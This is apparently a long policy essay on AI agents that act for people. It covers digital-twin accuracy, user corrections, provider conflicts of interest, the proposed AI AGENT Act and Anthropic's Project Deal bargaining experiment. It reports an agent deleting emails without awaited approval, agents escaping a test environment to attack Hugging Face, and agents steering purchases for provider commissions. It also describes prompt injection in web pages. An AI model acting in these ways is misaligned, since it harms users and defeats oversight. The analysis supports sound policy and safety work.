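The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey covering politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. The model's input never included the person's answer to the question it was predicting.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
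| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using someone's age, race, party and so on was barely better than ignoring who they were. The short paragraph was no better, which is discouraging for any assistant whose only information about its user is a few lines typed during set-up.

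But an agent may not need a two-hour interview. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. With bullet-point summaries of the interviews, it was 68.7 per cent. The researchers estimate that an interview states the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relies on how people in general would answer.

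Results like these are often given as a share of how consistently people repeat their own answers, which makes the results look better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) quotes 86 per cent for the earlier version of these simulations. By the same calculation, the 72.8 per cent in the table becomes 92 per cent. However, giving the most common answer for everyone would score 75 per cent without representing any individual.

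The participants also played five games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust a partner. The extra information didn't help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interview and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. This is a concern for agents that bargain, because splitting a bill with neighbours, as Ben might, is more like these games than like answering a question about religion.

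Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results on unfamiliar tasks in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin here is a model set up to answer as one specific person. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the model was given only demographic facts, the average was 0.15. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

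The twins' answers were no closer to the people's answers than those of versions that had only demographic facts. They were also closer to the answers the same model gave with no personal information than to the people's own answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.175 to the model without personal information and 0.252 to the person.

Correlation can improve without accuracy improving, as it did here. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate a feeling at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic facts might lead the model to predict 3 for both. A fuller profile might lead it to predict 3 and 5, which is the right order, but both predictions are still off by one point. In the repair fund, agents like this could correctly place Ana's preferred payment below Chi's but overstate both by $20, which would push the payment up.

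Park and colleagues did better on this point. With the interview and surveys, their simulations matched the person 73 per cent of the time, while a generic simulation did so 64 per cent of the time. Their newer model may explain some of the difference, but the questions probably explain more. The model could use a person's other survey answers to predict an answer in the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. An agent that has asked Chi about school rules and screen time can probably predict his view on the social media ban, but that doesn't show it can settle a dispute with his tenant. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

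A model can predict people's views with a low average error while capturing little about each person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's answers to personality questionnaires, and found that many models gave answers close to what they would have guessed for anyone. If most people score near the middle of a scale, guessing the middle for everyone produces a low average error, but nearly all of that error falls on people at the ends of the scale, who arguably need a representative most.

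### Who gets a worse likeness

Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, and for people who attended religious services moderately often. In a Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) concludes that surveys of digital twins are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith adds in a companion page, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

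Pew's results concern groups, but they also matter for individuals. For example, if a Republican differs from her party by supporting strict limits on carbon emissions, an agent that infers her views from her party will be wrong about her position on that issue.

More information about the person can reduce these gaps. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-predicted groups in the study by Park and colleagues. The last column shows how much the groups differed in how consistently they answered two weeks apart.

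| Groups compared by | Demographic facts only | Interview and surveys | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Some people change their answers more than others, so no agent could predict everyone equally well. After allowing for this, little of the gap remains in these three rows. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews alone widened the gap by race. People without a high-school degree made up only 2.3 per cent of the sample, against a target of 10.6 per cent, so the study provides little evidence about how well such agents would serve them.

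If these results hold elsewhere, people whose views don't fit their demographic profile would benefit most from a proper interview. Those who don't have time for one, or don't trust a company with their answers, would get an agent that relies on stereotypes.

### Few people correct their agents

Users are supposed to catch and correct these errors, but on Habermolt they rarely made corrections. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The others might all have been satisfied, so the figure doesn't show how many opinions were wrong, but it does suggest that the platform can't rely on its users to find the errors.

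Low and Duys think people don't check because the debates don't change anything. That is plausible, and Ben would probably look more carefully at an agent that was spending his money. But very few Vanguard investors chose a policy for voting their shares, even though their savings were at stake.

A set of 15 written critiques shows what users wanted to change. About half were prompted by an email that pointed users to high-risk opinions. Some users thought the agent had overstated their view. One of them changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agent was instructed not to hedge, which may have contributed to such errors. Other users wanted the agent to mention a second position they held, and one couldn't understand the opinion submitted in their name.

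The critiques came from 12 exchanges, and users saved a new version in 9 of them. In 2 of those 9, the user had added substantial text by hand. In one of the other 3, a user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted this point in its rewrite but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

Even a successful correction didn't change the agent's earlier contributions. If Chi corrects the agent's memory of him, the agent will use the new version in future opinions, but he has to find and fix the old opinions himself.

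This gets harder as the agent does more. Suppose the agent joins three debates a week, and a mistaken note about Chi's attitude to state regulation affects one opinion in five. After a month, he has two or three opinions to fix. After a year, he has about 31, scattered among 156 debates he didn't attend. Correcting the note still takes a minute, but finding its effects means reading everything the agent has written for him. The weekly email features one action, so an agent this busy produces unreviewed opinions faster than the email can include them. The problem is mostly hypothetical so far, because few people revise anything.

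### Trusting an agent because you helped to make it

One way to involve people more is to have them help build the agent, as Fell's participants did. He chose them from 112 respondents to a screening survey to cover a range of ages, technology at home and experience with AI. Each participant filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description that addressed the participant as "you".

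The corrections and first tests took place in a video interview of about an hour. When a participant's answers differed substantially from the agent's, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description and ran the agent again.

Participants toned down flattering claims about themselves. One said of being environmentally responsible, "whether I really am is another matter". Participants also added facts that no questionnaire would have asked for, such as that one would rather be cold and have beautiful windows.

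Some corrections worked too narrowly. The agents resisted ruling out a social tariff until their descriptions said explicitly that the participant preferred other kinds of help. After one such correction, the agent applied the same answer to a new proposal that involved a social tariff and opposed it, although the participant was neutral this time.

In other cases the person moved towards the agent's view. One participant favoured tying the tariff to off-peak hours because it might encourage people not to sit watching television all day. The agent instead stressed how hard it can be for households to shift their energy use. Although the agent had taken a different view, the participant decided it had cleverly captured everything they wanted. Several others thought their agent's answer was better than their own.

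Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. Participants saw only a few tests, most of which ended well because the participants had just fixed the problems. People tend to read general statements as personal when they are presented as personal (the Barnum effect). They also tend to like things they have helped to make. An agent that sounds fairer or more considerate than the person it represents may describe who that person would like to be.

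The study had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Fell also accepts that people's views on unfamiliar subjects like energy tariffs are unstable, and that their later answers are an imperfect standard. The participant who changed their mind about the tariff may have learned something. But if the agent influenced the view it was supposed to record, the person's approval can't show that the agent understood them.

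### What might make correction work

*Habermolt* proposes replacing the single memory document with separate entries, each linked to the opinions it influenced. If Chi corrected the note about state regulation, the platform could list the 31 affected opinions for him. This is the only proposed remedy that deals directly with the growing burden.

The case for organising a person's answers into a profile depends more on making correction easier than on improving prediction. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) organised 100 people's survey answers into profiles of their background, how they make decisions and what they value. Two small GPT-5.4 models predicted other answers about 1.2 percentage points more accurately from these profiles than from the raw answers. Most of the gain came from the part about what people value, and removing the headings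 made no detectable difference.

It may be hard to tell which entry influenced an opinion. An agent can name a note as the source of an opinion that came from the model's defaults, and some of the sameness on Habermolt may not come from anyone's memory. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that uses the question to search the person's earlier answers for relevant evidence. An agent could show Chi that evidence with each opinion. The platform could also delete a note, generate the opinion again and see whether it changes.

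The agent's rewrites often missed the point, so rewriting all 31 opinions automatically would be risky. Marking them as disputed until Chi has looked at them would be safer, at least in debates that are still open.

The team also suggests asking users who correct the agent whether it got them wrong or they have changed their mind. If the agent was wrong, the old opinions never represented Chi and need fixing. If he has changed his mind, they were accurate when the agent wrote them, and he may want to update only the open debates. The answers would also give the provider a rough count of the agent's errors, which it can't get from edits alone. But some people won't know which answer is true, and others, like the participant who came to share the agent's view of the tariff, won't correct it at all.

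Alerts for risky actions are easier to add. They would be more useful if the agent based them on the stakes as well as on mismatches with its memory. For example, the agent should message Ben before making an offer close to his $3,000 limit, even if the offer fits everything it has on file. Sending him more alerts about everything would probably teach him to ignore them.

All these measures depend on Chi or Ben responding. Low and Duys also want agents to recognise whether they have a real basis for speaking or are guessing. Letting agents abstain may not be enough, since Fell's agents could choose a neutral answer and never did. A provider could compare the agent's opinion with what the same model writes without the person's memory. If the two are nearly identical, the memory has probably contributed little. Chi may simply agree with the model's default opinion, but the agent can check by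 asking him one question about the ban before joining the debate.

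## Conflicts of interest between the user and the agent's provider

An agent can know exactly what a person wants and still buy something else. Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy a dehumidifier for her bedroom for less than $250. The agent also knows the size of the room and how badly she wants it dry, but the company that runs the agent may earn more from some dehumidifiers than from others.

### How a provider can steer a purchase

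The provider can influence the purchase before the agent compares any machines. If the agent searches only shops that pay the provider for orders, it might find 12 of the 40 suitable machines on sale. It might then drop 5 of those because the sellers' checkout pages work badly with the agent. That test sounds reasonable, but it could also favour the provider's own shop. The agent would then compare only 7 machines, and Ana would not learn about the other 33.

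Next, the agent compares what is left. Suppose two machines are equally good. One costs $180 and earns the provider nothing. The other costs $190 and earns it a 10 per cent commission, or $19. The agent could give each machine a score:

score = −price + w × commission

The weight the agent gives to a dollar for the provider, compared with a dollar for Ana, is w. The agent chooses the cheaper machine if w is 0, but once w is above 10/19, or about 0.53, it chooses the more expensive one, and Ana pays $10 more so that the provider can earn $19. She probably won't notice, because the machine works and costs less than her limit.

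An agent can act much as this formula describes without anyone writing it into the software. An instruction to prefer partners when products are "similar" can have much the same effect, because the model decides which products are similar. Training an agent to bring in more revenue could also have this effect, without leaving any instruction for an investigator to find.

The agent might also, by default, accept a $30 warranty, sign Ana up for regular filter deliveries or pay with the provider's own credit card. Any of these might suit her, but she would have to read the order closely to find out they were optional.

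The provider can also profit from what the agent learns. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), warns that an agent with access to many accounts can infer things its user never told it, such as an illness or money trouble. Ana's agent could guess from the dehumidifier and a few pharmacy orders that she has asthma. The provider could use that guess to choose which adverts she sees, or to estimate how much more she would pay.

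Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as their main example. In April 2025 the company introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that uses other companies' websites to buy products Amazon doesn't sell, while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon merged it into Alexa for Shopping, which bases its recommendations on a user's full shopping history, preferences and audio data. Shoppers get more choice, and Amazon gets a reason to keep them in its app, data on what they buy from its competitors, and a chance to favour its advertising partners. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, users don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

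This argument is based on incentives and includes no data on how often Alexa for Shopping recommends something worse for the user. Amazon could reasonably reply that a shop whose agent gives bad advice will lose customers. But customers will leave over bad advice only if they can tell it was bad, and a $10 overpayment is easy to miss.

### Agents that users control themselves

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) define a "platform agent" as one that a platform company controls and designs to serve the company's interests. They expect such agents to become the norm unless someone intervenes. They also distinguish a representative, who acts for one principal, from a go-between, who deals with both sides. A lawyer should be a representative, while a matchmaker is a go-between. Amazon is already a go-between for shoppers and sellers, so an agent it supplies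 might look to Ana like a representative while working as part of Amazon's go-between business.

They argue that platform agents would be worse than the platforms people use now. Targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns across millions of people and usually has little effect on any one of them. An agent would know its user more like a close friend does, and could adapt its persuasion to that person. Users who let an agent shop for them would also check less themselves. Switching agents would be hard, because a new one would lack the years of knowledge that made the old one useful.

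Platform companies have the users, data and money to build these agents first, and they can buy smaller rivals. The rapid adoption of Meta's Muse seems to fit the prediction.

Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build "agent advocates" instead. An agent advocate would act only for its user and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could read a platform's pages for Ana and show her the content without tracking or targeted adverts. If buyers and sellers each had one, they would depend less on an intermediary that takes a cut from both, although they would still need some service to find each other.

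To make such agents possible, the paper proposes three interventions:

- broad public access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own
- open standards for safety and for interoperability, which lets different companies' systems work together
- market regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors

Any one of these would achieve little without the others. An agent on Ana's laptop isn't much use if Amazon can block it. If Amazon allows the agent but owns the model it runs on, Amazon may still influence how the agent compares products.

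However, user control doesn't make an agent competent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, spread quickly although its designers built it without safety or security guardrails. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that an AI security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without waiting. No commission was involved, and she presumably understood the software far better than most users would.

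The call for safety standards is partly a response to this problem. A user can also hire a company to run an agent advocate, as long as the company has no competing obligations. That would suit people who don't want to maintain their own software. But Ana would again depend on a provider that needs income, and she would need some assurance about whose interests it will serve.

### A duty of loyalty for providers

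Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that the law make the companies that develop and deploy an agent fiduciaries for its user, as lawyers are for their clients. The companies would owe the user a duty of loyalty, which would require them to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest.

The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment. Existing law probably doesn't impose this duty, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, and Ana doesn't control Amazon. So the brief recommends that Congress create the duty by statute, using agency law as a template. The statute would be modeled on a 1974 employee benefits law, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions.

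The duty would include at least four obligations:

1. Developers and deployers would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
2. They would ensure that the agent doesn't steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
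4. For certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields such as finance, they would get the user's explicit consent before the agent acts.

According to the brief, the first obligation, disclosure, isn't enough because it helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. A customer using an agent may not see its reasoning or the options it rejected, and may have authorised the purchase in advance. A notice that the provider "may earn a commission" would also be true whether the agent ignored the commission or cost Ana $10, so she would learn from it that a conflict exists but not whether it affected her dehumidifier purchase.

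The third obligation has a similar weakness. It would let a provider use Ana's data for advertising or model training with her informed consent, and many people click through consent requests without reading them.

The word "materially" could also exclude small losses. A ten-dollar loss on one order may not count as material, yet a careful provider would aim for losses of that size. Regulators would need to consider losses across all users.

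The brief uses Amazon as its main example but proposes starting with fields such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist. That is probably easier, because companies there already have experience balancing duties to clients against duties to shareholders. But it might leave shopping agents without a fiduciary duty for years.

### What the AI AGENT Act would do

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill in the US Senate, would cover shopping from the start. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine listed it as pending shortly afterwards. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

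Warner seems to have changed little in the bill between the June draft (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and the version introduced in July (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Both versions have 25 pages and cite the same statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main provisions and lists no changes, though individual clauses may still differ.

The right of delegation in the June draft would let every user of a large online platform appoint one or more "custodial user agents". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The agent could manage the user's shopping, posts, account settings and other online interactions "on the same terms as a user", but would get no more access than the user has. The user would have to authorise the agent expressly and could revoke that authority at any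 time.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) compares this with older telecommunications rules. In 1968 US regulators made telephone monopolies let customers attach other companies' devices to the network, and a 1996 law let people keep their number when they changed provider. Both opened markets that the incumbents had controlled.

Platforms would have to maintain an interface for outside agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents functionally equivalent access, so Amazon couldn't give Alexa a faster connection than other agents. Platforms also couldn't redesign the interface to keep authorised agents out.

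Platforms could charge an agent's provider for unusually heavy use, such as checking a price thousands of times an hour, if the fee was in proportion to the cost and risk. They could also refuse an agent that fails their security standards, but would then have to report the reason to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and give the provider time to fix the problem. The June draft lists 14 days, in brackets. The provider could appeal to the FTC. Goodman expects disputes over access because the European Union has found similar rules hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

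**Duties to users.** Under the June draft, a custodial user agent would have to:

- keep the user's data private and secure
- avoid any conduct that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
- use data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or another secondary commercial purpose
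- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and make them available to the user
- get the user's express permission before passing its authority to another company's agent

Providers couldn't escape these duties through their terms of service or the user's consent. The table compares the duties with the obligations in the HAI brief.

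| Issue | Genasci Smith and colleagues | June draft of the AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | Providers must disclose them | No express duty to disclose them |
| Steering | Banned if it materially undermines the user's interests | Banned if it benefits the agent at the user's expense or harms the user foreseeably |
| Other uses of data | Allowed with informed consent | Banned for commercial purposes, even with consent |
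| High-stakes actions | Need explicit consent first | The FTC may set special terms for particular settings |

The draft is stricter on data. The June text sets the limit at what is "reasonably necessary". Warner's July summary, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), describes it as what is "strictly necessary", but this may just be loose summarising.

Read literally, the draft's ban on steering doesn't cover steering that earns the provider a commission. It bans conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which it defines as software, but commissions go to the software's provider. A court would probably apply the ban anyway, and an agent that cost Ana $10 to earn its provider a commission would presumably violate her reasonable expectations in any case. Adding "or its provider" would remove the doubt.

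Under the draft, providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let them register by vouching for their own compliance, and the FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't clearly require an agent to wait for the result, so a bad agent might have almost six months of access before anyone examined it.

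The FTC could recognise independent certification bodies that publish standards and assess agents periodically. No single agent provider or large platform could own such a body or supply most of its income. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies with its duties, so anyone who accuses it of a breach would have to prove it.

The FTC could remove a provider from the register for violations, and fine it. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting the fine. This would address small losses better than a test of material harm, because overcharging a million people by $10 each would count as a million violations.

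The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop technical standards, including standards for revocable permissions. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the June draft does not require providers to adopt these standards, and suggest making compliance a condition of registration.

### Which agents the bill would miss

The June draft of the bill defines a custodial user agent as one that a person authorises to deal with a large online platform. Ben's agent is negotiating with his neighbours' agents by email, so it probably wouldn't count, and its provider might owe him none of these duties in the roof dispute.

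Goodman reads the draft as also covering platforms' own agents, which would require Amazon to make Alexa serve the shopper. The FTC could set special terms for those agents. But agents must register to use the interface for outside agents, and Alexa already works inside Amazon's app. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the introduced bill as based on the assumption that people will get their agents from third parties. If Amazon could argue that Alexa needs no registration, the bill would regulate Amazon's competitors more tightly than Amazon.

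The draft also treats a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider. If Chi installs an open-source agent on his laptop to do his shopping, he may have to register with the FTC and promise to be loyal to himself. Kapoor and colleagues hope to encourage this kind of agent. Platforms need some way to check such agents, but a lighter procedure would make more sense for people who represent only themselves.

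### Who pays when agents ignore advertising

Much of the internet is free because companies observe what people do and sell the chance to influence it. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the bill could disrupt this model because agent providers couldn't use their customers' data for advertising, and loyal agents might ignore the adverts on the sites they visit. Providers might then turn to subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses.

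The June draft expressly allows providers to charge users. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) adds two other possible sources of income. One is contextual advertising, which is based on what the user is doing at the time, not on a profile of them. The other is commissions from affiliate links, as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests above the consumer's.

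A subscription could easily be worth paying for. At $5 a month, it would save Ana money if steering had been costing her $10 on each of more than six purchases a year. Someone who buys little, or has no money to spare, might get a weaker agent or none.

Contextual advertising has two problems. If an advert for dehumidifiers appears because Ana has just asked for one, the provider has arguably used her data for advertising, which the draft forbids. Such adverts also make sense when a person is looking at a page, but if the agent buys while Ana is asleep, an advert can influence only the agent, so the advertiser is paying to steer the agent's choice.

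Affiliate links are easier to defend. If two machines are equally good and have the same price, Ana is no worse off when the agent chooses the one that pays a commission. A rule allowing this depends on someone checking that the machines really were equal.

None of this replaces the money that platforms earn from showing people adverts, so some platforms would probably raise prices or charge sellers more. But users already pay for steering when it leads them to buy worse or more expensive products. No one has a good estimate of which cost would be larger.

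### Opening platforms to outside agents

The security objection is more serious, partly because of the bill's timing. Five days before Warner introduced it, the AI platform Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had broken into part of its systems. On the day he introduced it, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack.

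A law that makes platforms admit outside agents might give attackers another way in. An honest agent could also become dangerous through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A seller could use this to trigger an unwanted purchase or extract a customer's private information. Milder cases are harder to judge, because a product page written to appeal to agents might be ordinary marketing, and the bill doesn't distinguish that from manipulation. It also doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

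Warner's office says registration is meant to prevent malicious apps from posing as helpful ones, as did "This Is Your Digital Life", the app associated with the data company Cambridge Analytica. Under the June draft, platforms could set security standards and block agents that fail to meet them, are unregistered, or repeatedly facilitate fraud.

The best reply is that agents already use these platforms. An agent today typically logs in as its user, so the platform can't tell the two apart. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the platform therefore can't refuse an agent's request that goes beyond what the user authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as giving agents a separate door, where platforms can apply rules made for agents. That could make platforms safer than they are now.

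But the bill doesn't cover agents that control a user's browser, so a provider that dislikes the rules could avoid them by continuing to work through the browser. A separate access route for agents also wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since those agents had no permission to be there. The incident is a reason to take agent security seriously, but it is weak evidence against supervised access. The gap between registration and evaluation is a more serious weakness, and the FTC could close it by limiting what an agent may do until someone has examined it.

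### Checking whether an agent was loyal

A duty of loyalty does little if nobody can tell when a company has broken it. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, supports the bill's aims but doubts that the technology to enforce them exists yet. Records can show what an agent did, but no reliable method shows why, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice. When many agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them.

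Loyalty also depends on what the user wanted, which the agent often has to guess. Ana might care about price, noise, looks and how the maker treats its workers, but might not have mentioned them all. If her agent buys the $190 machine, the provider can argue that the agent inferred she wanted a quieter one. Goodman warns that such an honest mistake may be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing.

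Certification could make matters worse at first. If auditors can't yet test loyalty well, a certificate would prove little but still shift the burden of proof onto the person who complains.

Goodman answers her own objection by arguing that law can force technology to improve if institutions are capable enough. She led the work on a 2024 US government report on building up independent auditing, and she cites AI policy researcher Helen Toner's testimony to Congress on steps that would help.

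Auditors may also not need to know why an agent made a particular choice. Levitt and Syverson didn't need to when they compared estate agents' sales of their own houses with their sales of clients' houses. A shopping agent buys nothing for itself, so an auditor would have to construct the comparison. The auditor could give the agent 1,000 pairs of equally good products at the same price, with a commission on one product in each pair, chosen at random. An agent that ignores commissions should pick the product with the commission about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. If it picks that product 600 times, chance is not a plausible explanation.

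This test would also help distinguish honest mistakes from steering, since a misunderstanding about noise or looks should not vary with a commission that the auditor assigned at random. It would suit the June draft fairly well, because the draft holds a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents. However, a provider might submit a less biased version of the agent for the audit than the one it sells, so auditors would need to test the live product too. The test would also miss steering that happens earlier, if the agent's search never finds the better machine.

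### Whether existing consumer law is enough

Addressing these conflicts of interest may not require a new law. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and under its endorsement guidelines, companies should disclose connections that might affect the credibility of a recommendation. Both seem to cover an agent that secretly favours a paying partner. Using existing powers would also avoid setting detailed rules for products that change every few months.

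Genasci Smith and colleagues accept part of this. They think conflicts between providers and users could support a claim of unfairness, and note that the FTC has used its power over unfair practices more in recent years, for example against manipulative website designs. But the AI cases they cite from 2024 concerned marketing. The FTC acted against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its AI lawyer could do, and against Ascend Ecom for falsely claiming that its AI tools would earn people money. Unlike Ana, whose dehumidifier works well, customers in such cases can eventually see that the product didn't work.

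Private lawsuits have the same limitation. Few people would discover that their agent had steered them, and hardly anyone would sue over $10. The June draft gives users a way to complain to the FTC but no express right to sue.

Newer AI laws don't clearly fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended use, and state laws in the US mostly cover decisions in listed areas such as jobs, housing and insurance. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans designated platforms from favouring their own products, which is close to the brief's proposal, but it doesn't apply in the United States.

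So existing law could probably cover a flagrant case, especially if a provider had promised impartial advice. The bill would add a rule that applies before anyone complains, and records that might reveal a violation.

But both routes depend on the FTC. Goodman points to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies. She thinks the bill, especially its registration requirement, may assume more independence than the FTC now has. An administration could press the agency to deregister a company it disliked, or to overlook violations by one it favoured. Independent certification bodies would help only a little, because the FTC decides which of them to recognise.

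## When some people have stronger agents than others

A loyal agent can still get its principal a bad deal if the counterparty's agent bargains better. Suppose Ben sells a broken folding bicycle through an agent that runs on a small, cheap model. The agent does its best and gets $38, but with a stronger model it would have got $65 from the same buyer.

Those are real prices from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, which ran a small market partly to find out whether people with better agents would have an advantage.

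### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each of them $100 to spend. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary English on the company's Slack, and nobody could step in once trading had begun.

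Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was one of the all-Opus ones. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods afterwards. Participants didn't learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey.

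The table compares outcomes for people represented by Opus and people represented by Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | With Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of an item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of an item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
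| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so the price differences are about a fifth of a typical price. The average person made about 5.4 deals in the market that counted, so two extra deals is a large gain. But some of those extra deals may have been for goods that Haiku users would otherwise have bought, so giving everyone Opus would probably add fewer than two deals per person.

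The price estimates compare the same item across markets. For example, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35. People were randomly assigned a model, but which deals went through was not random. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the estimated price difference comes from that rather than from its skill at haggling.

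The sample was small, and the participants were all volunteers who worked for Anthropic, the company that makes the agents. They were trading with colleagues for small sums, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. Strangers with more at stake might bargain much harder against a weak agent, or might watch their own agents more closely.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also supports the basic result. In its tests, models from several companies bargained with one another over consumer goods, and larger models generally bargained better. The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were about equal.

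### Why people did not see that they had lost out

The participants also rated how fair each deal was. A score of 4 meant that it was balanced, while 1 and 7 meant that it strongly favoured one side or the other. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06.

Before the survey, Anthropic showed people their results from all four markets, without revealing which model had produced them. Twenty-eight people had used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their Opus results, but 11 preferred their Haiku results.

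The experiment wasn't designed to explain this, but there are some plausible reasons. Nobody knows the correct price of a broken bicycle, so if Ben told his agent he would take $30, $38 looks like a success. People may also care more about what they end up with than about a couple of dollars. The agents' choices could matter a lot here, since one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Finally, people could only rate the fairness of deals that happened, so the two deals a Haiku user missed couldn't lower the average.

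The experiment was too small to show that people can't tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the Opus results for the preference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so a modest majority may have noticed something. But outside an experiment, Ben would have even less to go on, because he would sell his bicycle once and see one price.

### How an agent gains influence over a group

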